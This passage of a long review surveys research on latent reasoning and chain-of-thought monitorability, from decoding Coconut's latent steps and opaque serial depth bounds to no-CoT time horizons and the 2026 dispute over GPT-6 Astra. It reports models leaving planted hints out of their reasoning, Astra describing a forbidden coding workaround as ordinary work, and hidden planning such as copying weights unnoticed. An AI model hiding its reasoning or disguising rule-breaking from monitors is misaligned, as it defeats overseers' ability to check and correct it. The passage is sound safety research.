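To give the tokens a use, the researchers at IBM trained the model on examples that contained a question, a written solution, a string of the new tokens and an answer. They blocked the answer from drawing on the written solution directly, so any useful information from the solution had to pass through the positions of the new tokens. Then they removed the written solutions and trained the model to produce the tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, they applied reinforcement learning, with another model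 grading the responses.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B trained to reason in new tokens instead of words scored 90.8%, using an average of 144 tokens per problem. The same model trained to reason in words scored 92.6% with 1,671 tokens. Shuffling the new tokens lowered accuracy by about 8 points, so their order matters. The model came to use some of them much more often than others, as people do with words.

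A choice among 64 tokens carries only 6 bits, a third of what an ordinary token can carry. The method did not do badly despite this, which suggests that narrow bandwidth is not the main limit on written reasoning and that much of an ordinary chain of thought is padding, at least on problems of this difficulty. The activations at the new positions can also do parallel computation that the chosen tokens don't reveal, as with trained filler tokens.

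The saving was smaller on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, the model still generated an average of 3,438 tokens per problem. At most 128 of these could come from the new vocabulary, so it wrote thousands of tokens of ordinary text in its response.

Ramji and colleagues place their method between written reasoning and fully hidden reasoning. Unlike in Coconut, every step still has to pass through a discrete token that a developer can record and count. But unlike the jargon that Jose found in models trained by reward, these tokens didn't start out as words, so a reader would have to work out what each one means from how the model uses it.

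### Decoding the latent steps

Researchers can check which tokens a vector of activations would have produced, as Liu and colleagues did with the layers of ordinary reasoning models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined the ten most likely tokens at each latent step in Coconut and CODI. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2, the most likely token was 30 at one latent step, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end.

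To check this on the whole test set, the researchers wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, looking for each number in a correct solution at the right place in the sequence. It also accepted numbers from the question itself. Across four models, it found a complete solution in 65% to 93% of the problems that the models answered correctly. It found solutions borrowed from other problems at most 8% of the time, so chance matches don't explain the result.

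When the models answered incorrectly, the program found a correct solution only 24% to 36% of the time. This is partly to be expected, since a model with the wrong answer may have followed a wrong method. So Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for the steps without knowing a solution in advance. They guessed which sum each latent step might represent, changed one number in the question, and checked whether the decoded result changed to match. In the Coconut model based on GPT-2, every step passed at least one of three such checks in 93% of the correct answers, and all three in 67%. Wrong answers again yielded fewer complete solutions, by up to 62 percentage points.

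This makes latent reasoning look less opaque than its critics feared, though it is least readable in the cases where a reader would most want to see what went wrong. There are also good reasons to expect other models to be harder to read. Coconut and CODI learned their latent steps from written ones, which may be why the steps still resemble sums. When the researchers replaced GPT-2 with a larger model, Llama 3.2 1B, the share of Coconut's solutions they could verify fell by up to 49 percentage points, although CODI's hardly changed. The researchers' method also works only for arithmetic with numbers that are single tokens.

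By contrast, Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Lu and colleagues (2025) decoded the activations of Geiping and colleagues' looped model and found evidence against a step-by-step calculation. The decoded tokens also became less meaningful at greater depth. This model had learned to loop during its original training on text, without written solutions to copy one step at a time.

*Reflections on Neuralese* gives a more general reason to doubt such translations. Feeding a vector back into the model is worthwhile only if the vector contains information that a token would lose, and translating it into its most likely tokens loses the same information. This may not matter for grade-school math, because the useful content of a step is often a single number. But a latent step that combined twenty considerations at once might have no short translation.

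### Engineering reasons for and against

Latent reasoning would greatly reduce the amount of text a model has to write. Users wait while a model writes thousands of tokens, and each token takes up memory for as long as the model needs to refer back to it. Looped models also need fewer parameters because they reuse them. A small looped model can do some of the work of a large model on a device with little memory, and when thousands of processors train it together, they have fewer parameters to synchronize. *13 Arguments* adds that, in the long run, a model with latent steps can do everything that a model with written steps can do, since it could still write its steps out.

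The main drawback of feedback is slower training, because the model can no longer process every position at once. If each position in a 4,000-token document needs the final activation of the one before, the model must make 4,000 passes in a row. Hao and colleagues avoided most of this by adding latent steps only after the original training, and only a few at a time, but even six latent steps need seven passes. Loops within a token avoid this problem because no position depends on another's final activation. They still make each pass longer, so the model trains on less data in the same amount of time.

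This drawback matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its attempts one token at a time anyway. Companies have been using a growing share of their computing power for that stage, which *13 Arguments* counts in favour of latent reasoning. But Ouro didn't benefit from reinforcement learning. Fast text-generation software assumes every token takes the same path through the model, which conflicts with Ouro's ability to stop looping early on easy tokens. When Zhu and colleagues fixed the number of loops at four, training ran normally but scores didn't improve. They suspect that models this small had little left to gain after training on so many written solutions.

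Feeding an activation back in skips the rounding that a written token provides, so small errors can build up. Coconut ran for only six latent steps, too few to show whether errors would ruin a chain of thousands. Training is also difficult because the gradient must pass back through every step and can grow or fade on the way, a problem known in recurrent networks since the 1990s. *SIM-CoT* (2025) aims to make training more stable by giving the model a training signal for every latent step, whereas Coconut learns only from the text that follows.

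The best argument for reasoning in words may be that models can already do it. The internet contains an enormous amount of written reasoning, and nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in activations. Coconut trained without its stages did worse on GSM8K than a model that answered immediately. The methods of Deng, Hao and Ramji all used written solutions to train the model to work without them. Ouro learned to loop from ordinary text, but it also trained on millions of written solutions before it attempted competition problems, and it still writes out its reasoning when it solves them.

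Legible reasoning also helps the people who build and use a model. They can see why the model misread an instruction, and a company can check the reasoning for misuse. One reader of *13 Arguments* suggested that legible reasoning could also make models more capable, because a model can read its own written chain. Developers could have the model find and correct mistakes in the chain, then train it on the edited version if the results improved.

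The essay appeared before the dispute over GPT-6 Astra, when its author could say that no latent reasoning model worked at scale. The author was unsure whether one ever would. Experiments published since then have mostly been small. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), for example, tests Coconut and CODI on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Companies don't publish everything they build, so these experiments are weak evidence about the companies' largest models. The essay's author also doubted that companies would keep reasoning readable for long on safety grounds alone if latent models turned out to be much more capable.

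## 2025–2026: Measuring how much reasoning goes unwritten

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues gave two reasons to expect that developers could monitor AI systems by reading their chains of thought. One was that hard tasks require written steps, since an ordinary transformer has no other way to carry a long calculation forward. The other was that models tend to write out their reasoning even when the task doesn't require it.

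The first reason depends on what dangerous behaviour involves, as well as on how transformers work. An AI system able to do serious harm, such as copying its own weights to another computer unnoticed, would probably have to plan carefully, and Korbak and colleagues argue that such planning needs working memory. Complexity theory gives this some support. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if some widely believed conjectures hold, no shallow circuit can solve a standard planning problem that involves choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random. A particular harmful plan could still be short, though.

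This argument holds only if a model cannot do much reasoning between one readable token and the next. Developers could undermine it by adding hidden steps to the architecture, or by improving training so that a model can do more with the same layers.

The second reason depends on models keeping a habit like the one Dhoot found, of writing about hints they could have decoded silently. The habit would have to last through all later training, including any that rewards short chains of thought or reasoning that looks good to a reader.

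### Counting the steps between readable tokens

In March 2026, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind proposed a measure for architectures that they called opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something people can read.

They first define the depth of any function *f*, including the one a neural network computes:

depth(*f*) = the minimum, over circuits that compute *f*, of the longest path from input to output.

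Each gate handles at most two numbers. The definition takes the shallowest circuit, so the result doesn't depend on how engineers wrote the software. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without that limit, a circuit could store the answer to every possible input in a table, and its depth would never much exceed the size of the input, however long the original calculation was.

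Nobody can search through all possible circuits, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth. The network is almost such a circuit, and we only need to break its larger operations into gates with two inputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show this on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

| Part of the network | Operations that must happen in sequence | Depth |
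|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply, then replace negative results with 0 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply, add four numbers in two rounds, then replace negative results with 0 | 4 |
| Output | Multiply, then add four numbers in two rounds | 3 |

For a language model, the researchers mark which points in the computation people can read. From each of these points, they trace every path back to the previous readable one. The length of the longest path gives the bound on how much reasoning can go unwritten. In an ordinary transformer, every token is readable, so the longest path is a single forward pass.

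These are their bounds for the Gemma 3 models, where *T* is the number of tokens in the text:

| Model | Bound | At the longest text the model accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T* | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ *T* | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ *T* | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ *T* | 11,662 |

The logarithm comes from attention, which adds up numbers from many positions. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 operations to the depth of the smallest model and 20 to the largest. Model size affects depth more, but the largest model has only 2.6 times the depth of the smallest, with about 27 times as many parameters.

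### What other designs allow

The same method shows how quickly depth can grow when a model does more of its computation in activations. In the table, *L* is the number of layers and *D* is the length of the list of activations at each position.

| Design | How the bound grows |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | *L* × (log *T* + log *D*) |
| Recurrent layers in place of attention | (*L* + *T*) × log *D* |
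| Latent chain of thought that people can't read | The depth of one pass times the number of latent steps |
| Lasting memory that people can't read | No limit |

Recurrent layers let a hidden calculation continue from token to token through the whole text. With 26 layers and 32,768 tokens, the first factor rises from 26 to 32,794. A latent chain of thought also lets results return to the first layer. With a lasting memory, the hidden calculation has no bound, because any amount of earlier computation could have gone into the memory's contents.

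Many recent models are mixtures of experts. A layer in these models has many small feedforward networks, called experts, instead of one large one, and a routing step chooses a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote software that computes depth bounds automatically, and its results suggest that these models are shallower than dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. This is expected because the experts in a layer run in parallel, so adding more of them lets the layer store more but hardly lengthens any path through it.

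Later figures don't all fit the pattern. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of 13,750 for Gemma 4 31B, a dense model, and 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. The routing may add depth, or the software may have missed a shorter circuit. Two minor rescaling routines inflated the count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in a similar way.

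### DiffusionGemma's intermediate guesses

All these bounds depend on a judgment about what people can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest judging this either by testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning using only the information at that point, or by looking at what training encouraged the model to put there. If the model learned to imitate human writing, its output is probably readable, but less so the more other rewards have shaped it.

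The decision matters a great deal for DiffusionGemma, a Google model that revises a whole block of text at once instead of writing from left to right. It starts with 256 random tokens, called a canvas, and revises them up to 48 times. Each revision is a forward pass in which a position can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.

Two things pass from one revision to the next. One is the current text, which anyone can read. The other is a vector for each position that blends the vectors of all possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities:

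*s* = *p*(cat) × *e*(cat) + *p*(dog) × *e*(dog) + …

Here *e*(cat) is the list of numbers that represents "cat" inside the model. The blend lets the model represent several options at one position without showing them in the text.

If the blends count as unreadable, a hidden calculation can run through all 48 revisions, and the bound is 608,016 operations, 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model from which Google built DiffusionGemma. If they count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the ordinary model's. The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions. The two bounds imply that each extra revision adds 12,435 operations, so stopping there would lower the ratio from 28.6 to roughly 8 to 10.

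Engels and colleagues then tested whether the blends are readable. At every position, they kept only the information about the eight most likely tokens, or about tokens with a probability of at least 3%. Neither change lowered the model's scores on programming, mathematics and science questions, so a short list of tokens could carry everything the model needed from one revision to the next.

A list of tokens could still be a code, so the researchers ran the model on 800 real user prompts and compared the listed tokens with its final text. Most of the tokens above the probability threshold were the final word at that position, a word close to it in meaning, or a word that ended up nearby. The lists of eight contained many meaningless tokens, mainly because the model was often sure of one word in the late revisions, and the other seven were close to arbitrary. The blends seem to contain guesses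 about the text and little separate reasoning.

This is good evidence for the smaller figure, at least for this model. Reading the lists would be hard work, though, because eight tokens at each of 256 positions make 2,048 tokens per revision. The lists also don't show how the model got from one revision to the next. Engels and colleagues found early signs that DiffusionGemma sometimes reasons out of order, settling later parts of the text before earlier ones. They also had a second model extract information from the written reasoning, and it did about as well with DiffusionGemma as with Gemma 4. They warn that a similar model could become much harder to read if developers trained it heavily with rewards only for the final answer.

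### Deciding before training what counts as readable

Engels and colleagues needed a finished model and a series of experiments to settle the matter. Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wanted a rule that people could apply to a design before anyone trains it. The version they published in November 2026 considers where a model's intermediate outputs come from, and it ignores whether anyone can follow them. To count as readable, an output must meet these conditions:

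- The model first learned to produce human-understandable material at that point, by imitating it in pretraining. Code, images and audio count as well as prose.
- Virtually all the tokens it can produce there got their meanings from pretraining. A few others are allowed if they have a fixed purpose, such as marking the end of a text.
- Developers haven't changed the model so that it treats those tokens as a different kind of data.

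They add that training must not send gradients back through the token to the computation that produced it. Ordinary training can't do this, because gradients don't pass through the choice of a token. If they did, training would adjust the output in whatever direction helped the next layer, and the output could soon lose its ordinary meaning.

Sheffield and colleagues call the result NLS depth. They also replace the polynomial limit on circuit size with a fixed cap of 10²⁶ gates.

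By this standard, a chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish still counts as readable, because the model started from ordinary language and writes in the same tokens. The 64 new tokens that Ramji and colleagues added to a model don't count, even though a developer can record every one, because they had no meaning until the model was trained to use them. A sum of several token vectors fed into the model doesn't count either, because the model saw nothing like it in pretraining.

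English text can also fail the test. Suppose developers train a model to translate its activations into sentences and back. The output looks like ordinary English but is used to store the activations, so the path through it counts as opaque.

Distillation, in which one model trains on another's output, is harder to judge. Sheffield and colleagues allow it, even when the first model's text is garbled. But a low-depth model might learn skills from a high-depth model's output that it couldn't have developed in readable text, so they want companies to disclose any training on the output of high-depth models.

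Under these rules DiffusionGemma's blends would probably count as unreadable, since they are weighted sums of token vectors. The model would then get something like the larger of its two ratios, despite the evidence that people can interpret the blends. The rules can't take that evidence into account because they don't use experiments. For the same reason, a company can compute the figure while it is still choosing an architecture, and it can't lower the figure by picking a convenient test of readability. Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting the figure alongside direct measurements, and I think it makes sense only alongside them.

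### Why a ceiling isn't a measurement

A depth bound limits what a model could do without measuring what it actually does. The bounds for Gemma 3 follow from the architecture, so a copy with random weights would have the same ones, even though it could do nothing useful. Geiping and colleagues' failed model ignored its earlier loops, but its bound would still have included all 32 loops. Coconut's bound also includes latent steps that the model hardly needed for the logic puzzles.

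A low bound doesn't guarantee safety either. A few thousand sequential operations may be enough for a bad decision that takes no planning, and each operation can include a vast amount of parallel work. Researchers have to test a model on problems to find out how much it can do in a single pass.

### Three minutes without written steps

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), Ward, Gould, Woodruff and many colleagues at Redwood Research and elsewhere tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5, using 43 sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from writing any reasoning before they answered.

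They measured the difficulty of a question by how long a person takes to solve it with a calculator, pencil and paper. For each model, they fitted a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time and *b* sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance is exactly one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

As a second measure of difficulty, they had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, try each question eight times, and took the fewest reasoning tokens it used in a successful attempt. Both measures showed a steady rise.

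| | Human time | o3-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | about 3 minutes | about 1,500 |
| Time to double | 373 days | 437 days |
| 95% interval for doubling | 167–691 days | 341–571 days |
| Projection for 2028 | about 7 minutes | about 3,700 |
| Projection for 2030 | about 25 minutes | about 12,000 |

The human times are the weakest part of the design. For some question sets the researchers had real data or ran small trials, but for the rest they used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7. Reassuringly, the doubling time stayed roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times. Some questions also test recall, and a model that remembers the fact can answer them without reasoning.

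A task that takes a person three minutes may take a model fewer sequential steps, because the model can try many approaches in parallel and knows far more than the people who set the benchmark times. The growth in the time horizon is still hard to explain by depth, since Sheffield and colleagues expect the depth of models to double every three to four years, while the time horizon has doubled in about one year. Most of the improvement probably comes from models doing more within each layer.

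Models allowed to write out their reasoning have improved even faster, with their time horizon on software tasks doubling about every 182 days. The two trends separated after GPT-4, when most progress began to come from written reasoning. A larger share of models' ability now depends on writing, although they can also do more without it than before.

Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether its situation looks like a test, but they doubt it is enough for long-term plans to gain power. Twenty-five minutes would allow much more. They describe their figures as a lower bound on hidden reasoning, because answering immediately is an unfamiliar format for reasoning models and better prompts could raise the scores.

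Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had already found that when models had to answer mathematics problems immediately, recent ones scored higher if the prompt included filler tokens or repeated the problem several times. Lanham and colleagues had seen no benefit from filler tokens in 2023, so newer models seem to have learned to use the extra positions without special training.

Repetition may help because the model processes the opening words of a problem before it has seen the question. In a second copy, every word can draw on the whole of the first. Neither method adds much depth. The formula for Gemma 3 1B gives only 32 more operations for a text 16 times as long. A model's ability to solve problems without written steps can therefore improve while its depth bound barely changes.

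### How well models control their written reasoning

A model that needs written steps could still undermine monitoring if it could shape them to suit a reader. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported on CoT controllability, the company's term for a model's ability to control properties of its chain of thought in ways that make it harder to monitor.

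The researchers couldn't easily test this in models that were trying to hide something, so they measured whether models follow instructions about how to reason. They combined existing benchmark questions with harmless instructions, such as reasoning only in lowercase letters, to make more than 13,000 tasks. A model's score was the share of its chains of thought in which it followed the instruction.

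*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a conference paper, reports how well 13 reasoning models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as to work through a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". All 13 did badly, and the frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like the genetics one 5% of the time. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. They were much better at following such instructions in their answers.

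Larger models had somewhat more control, and telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. Longer reasoning lowered the scores. Reinforcement learning seemed to lower them too, since a small open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten while it trained on mathematics. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay that way. It began publishing the scores for new models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

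A low score is only limited reassurance, because leaving out one fact may be much easier than keeping to an unusual style for thousands of words. When Anthropic planted hints in questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 usually left the hints out of their reasoning without being told to.

### What moved OpenAI's two proxies

Eight months later OpenAI was less optimistic. Its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, found that pretraining and architecture affected no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data affected CoT controllability. Both measures are proxies for monitorability, and a higher value of either is worse for monitoring.

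The pretraining result concerns perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(token)),

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without written steps.

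Pretraining rewards silent reasoning because people leave out most of their thinking when they write. A textbook may give the result of a calculation without the working, and a detective story names the culprit long after giving the clues. To predict the result or the name well, a model has to do the missing reasoning before it writes the answer. Anything that makes a model better at prediction therefore tends to make it better at silent reasoning.

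draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link and asked all the leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to their no-CoT time horizons. If the link holds, silent reasoning may now be improving faster than Ward and colleagues' trend, which ends with GPT-5.5. OpenAI released its perplexity scores in late November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, they show little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a huge improvement by GPT-6.2.

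Such comparisons are rough because some older models split text into tokens differently, and longer tokens make each prediction harder even for an equally capable model. OpenAI also had little text that its models hadn't trained on.

Some changes in architecture also improved silent reasoning, as one would expect from designs that add hidden steps, such as recurrent depth. A depth bound can reflect these changes, but it wouldn't reflect an improvement from better pretraining, which leaves the architecture the same.

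OpenAI now reported that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its chain of thought, which seems to contradict the March finding that the small model lost control during its training. Both could be right. The small model trained on mathematics alone, which did not reward it for following instructions about style. Companies train their main products on many kinds of tasks, and some of these reward following instructions carefully. That habit could spread to the reasoning even if no reward applies to it directly.

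Training on text that other models wrote can raise controllability too. If much of that text comes from models that already control their reasoning well, a new model could learn the skill by imitating them. Such training may also weaken the link to human writing, which was part of why Korbak and colleagues hoped for legible text.

OpenAI's researchers call both proxies imperfect. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can reason in lowercase on request may have no tendency to conceal anything. Even so, they expect ordinary progress to make monitoring harder as models become more intelligent, because companies want better predictors and are unlikely to give up reinforcement learning or generated data while these improve their models. This matters to OpenAI because it relies on monitorability in its safety cases, the structured arguments that a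 system is safe enough to train or use.

Evidence from outside the company supports this. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

### Training models to write informative reasoning

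OpenAI's earlier paper *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. Developers could therefore make a model somewhat easier to monitor by letting it think for longer than it needs to, though its answers would be slower and more expensive.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this with mutual information:

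information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty about the output after reading the chain.

If a reader could predict the output equally well without the chain, the value is zero. The reward needs no examples of bad behaviour and no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy a particular monitor. They and two colleagues tested the reward on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one model that had learned to compress its reasoning. Monitorability improved in all three. In models with undamaged reasoning, the training made it easier to predict unsafe responses from the text.

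Their method rewards the content of the reasoning, which OpenAI has committed not to do directly with its frontier models. It also can't make a model need written steps again to reach its output. A chain of thought may predict the output perfectly because the model reached the output first and then wrote a clear justification for it. If models can do more and more without written steps, this training would preserve the habit of writing them, and monitoring would increasingly depend on that habit.

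## September–December 2026: The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*, published on 1 September 2026, was the first report that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth. The technique reportedly improved the model's performance, but less of the thinking in Astra and similar models would be visible. Until then, models with recurrent depth had mostly been research projects with a few billion parameters.

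Hashim reported that Ryan Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Within hours Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race into unmonitorability. He said the depth of the computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", its model from 2023. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, lead authors of the 2025 paper on monitorability, made similar statements. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki was also an author of that paper, which had asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability.

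### What OpenAI has confirmed

The claim about recurrent depth rests on one unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development. Pachocki didn't deny it, and when Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. Kahn (2026) writes in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. That would confirm the claim, but Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI disputes The Information's report. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objects to the conclusion about transparency but not to the description of the architecture, though it hasn't said so.

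*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted the day after the report, gives the most detailed account of the likely design. It has the same author as *13 Arguments*. According to the essay, The Information compared OpenAI's approach to the looped model that Geiping and colleagues built in 2025, which normally carries nothing extra from one token to the next.

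| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | One unnamed source |
| The design resembles Geiping and colleagues' | The Information's report |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's public statement |
| Astra runs its loop three or four times | A guess in the essay |
| Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models | OpenAI's published tests |

A looped transformer such as the one by Geiping and colleagues writes a token after each set of loops, and its chain of thought continues from there. Some press accounts made the design sound more extreme than this. Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer, which would be true of a model that did all its reasoning in activations.

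Pachocki said OpenAI would share more about Astra's architecture later. It doesn't seem to have done so by early December.

### What the system card reports

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Most of the comparisons are with GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor.

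In the main tests, Astra did a task and a second model then answered a question about what it had done. For example, the second model might have to tell whether a planted hint had influenced an answer, or which steps Astra had used on a problem with only a few possible solutions. OpenAI scored the second model by

share of real cases it detected × share of other cases it correctly cleared,

so a reader that detects 80% of the cases and clears 90% of the rest scores 0.72. The second model saw the chain of thought alone, the actions and outputs alone, or everything.

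The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of text when it could read only the chain of thought. It also did worse when it could see everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains that often left out the evidence, and because more of its chains were empty or nearly empty. The gap was especially large at medium reasoning effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol. Much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length.

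The gap didn't close on two sets of tasks. In one set, on health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed independent of the opinion. Anthropic had found the same kind of omission in models with ordinary architectures in its experiments with planted hints. In the other set, on coding, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as normal work on the structure of the code, whereas Sol more openly called it a way around the rule. OpenAI didn't consider this wording proof of deliberate concealment.

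Astra's actions and final answers were easier to interpret than Sol's. Some of that improvement came from flaws in the tests, but Astra did mention the patient's opinion more often in its answers to the health questions. Its final answers to those questions were therefore a better guide to what had influenced the model, even though its chain of thought was a worse one.

### Half an hour without written steps

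OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models when it wasn't allowed to reason in text. This included tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't move its working into the answer. The UK AI Security Institute measured the change before the release:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on competition mathematics with no written steps | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
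| Chains of thought that followed an instruction about how to reason | 48% | 93% |

The institute warned that the estimate of Astra's time horizon may be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training. The institute's tests were also brief, and it drew no overall conclusion about Astra's monitorability.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* separately supports the size of the jump. It used the question sets that had given GPT-5.5 a time horizon of about three minutes, and put Astra's between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra answered nearly every question correctly, leaving few hard ones to show where it starts to fail. The same project had earlier projected a time horizon of only about 7 minutes by 2028.

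Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that require serial reasoning, such as following a chain of lookups. Extra depth should help most with such tasks, but a model that makes better use of the same number of layers would also improve on them.

The institute could generally understand Astra's raw reasoning, though Astra wrote in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5 and used more phrases with no clear meaning. Some of these phrases would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. The institute tested single exchanges, and it had early evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible later in a long task.

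Outside testers depend on what OpenAI lets them read. On long simulated cybersecurity tasks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries the institute expected from the public interface were missing. Apollo Research could read Astra's chain of thought on two of its three days of testing. It had never had access to Sol's, so it had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5.

### A factor of two

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so Pachocki's figure gives Astra's depth only relative to GPT-4's. If GPT-4 has 100 layers, Astra could do up to about 200 sequential steps per token. For a calculation with 100,000 sequential steps, GPT-4 would have to pass intermediate results through the text at least 1,000 times, and Astra about 500 times, so Astra still couldn't keep a long calculation hidden. Hashim concludes that such a model hardly counts as neuralese, since GPT-4 could do little per token.

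AI safety researcher Fabien Roger had earlier proposed that a model still relies mainly on text as long as it never does more than 100,000 serial operations between readable tokens. By this definition, Astra is far below the limit. Roger counted about 400 serial operations in a forward pass of GPT-3, so 250 such passes in a row would be within the limit.

The comparison with GPT-4 leaves out the models that came between the two. Open models have hardly become deeper since 2023, and Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. In that case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors and still match Pachocki's description. At the usual rate of growth, about 22% a year, a tripling would take more than five years. (His wording also allows Astra to be shallower than GPT-4.)

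Even a modest increase in depth may matter a lot for problems that take a few minutes. The essay on Astra's architecture cites a result from the research on time horizons, in which 1.3 times as many layers corresponded to twice the time horizon. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of layers would multiply the horizon by about 6, and tripling it by about 18. The jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes, a factor of 8.6, would require about 2.3 times as many layers.

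That is within the range that Sheffield and colleagues consider possible, but it doesn't show that looping caused the jump. The figure of 1.3 comes from open models that also differed in other ways, and the researchers have little confidence in its exact value. Repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The calculation shows only that "within a factor of two" is compatible with a large change in what a model can do without writing out its steps.

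Greenblatt raised a different problem, which is that the number of loops in a looped model may be adjustable, so Pachocki's figure could describe a low setting. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could easily deploy Astra with much greater depth, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether it would perform better that way. Geiping and colleagues' model could use more loops than it normally had in training, while Zhu and colleagues' model, Ouro, got worse after four or five. It is not publicly known which of these models Astra resembles.

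It also isn't clear whether Pachocki counted depth per token or over a whole response. If Astra shared stored activations in the way MBaert warned about, the longest hidden calculation could run across many tokens, and a per-token figure would understate its depth. Nothing in the public reports suggests that Astra does this, but OpenAI could rule it out by giving the depth for a whole response.

### Pachocki's other reasons

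In his first reply, Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". He explained these reasons on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*, writing that a model's reasoning increasingly blends with its messages to people and other AI systems and with its use of tools. OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning, but it has to supervise many of those interactions, so the boundary between the two becomes harder to keep. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining makes them much smarter even when they write no steps.

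OpenAI's tests of Astra support the last two points but don't rule out architecture as a further cause. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, which rose especially during reinforcement learning. The card contains no such statement about Astra's ability to solve problems silently, and an OpenAI study in November found that both pretraining and architecture affect that ability.

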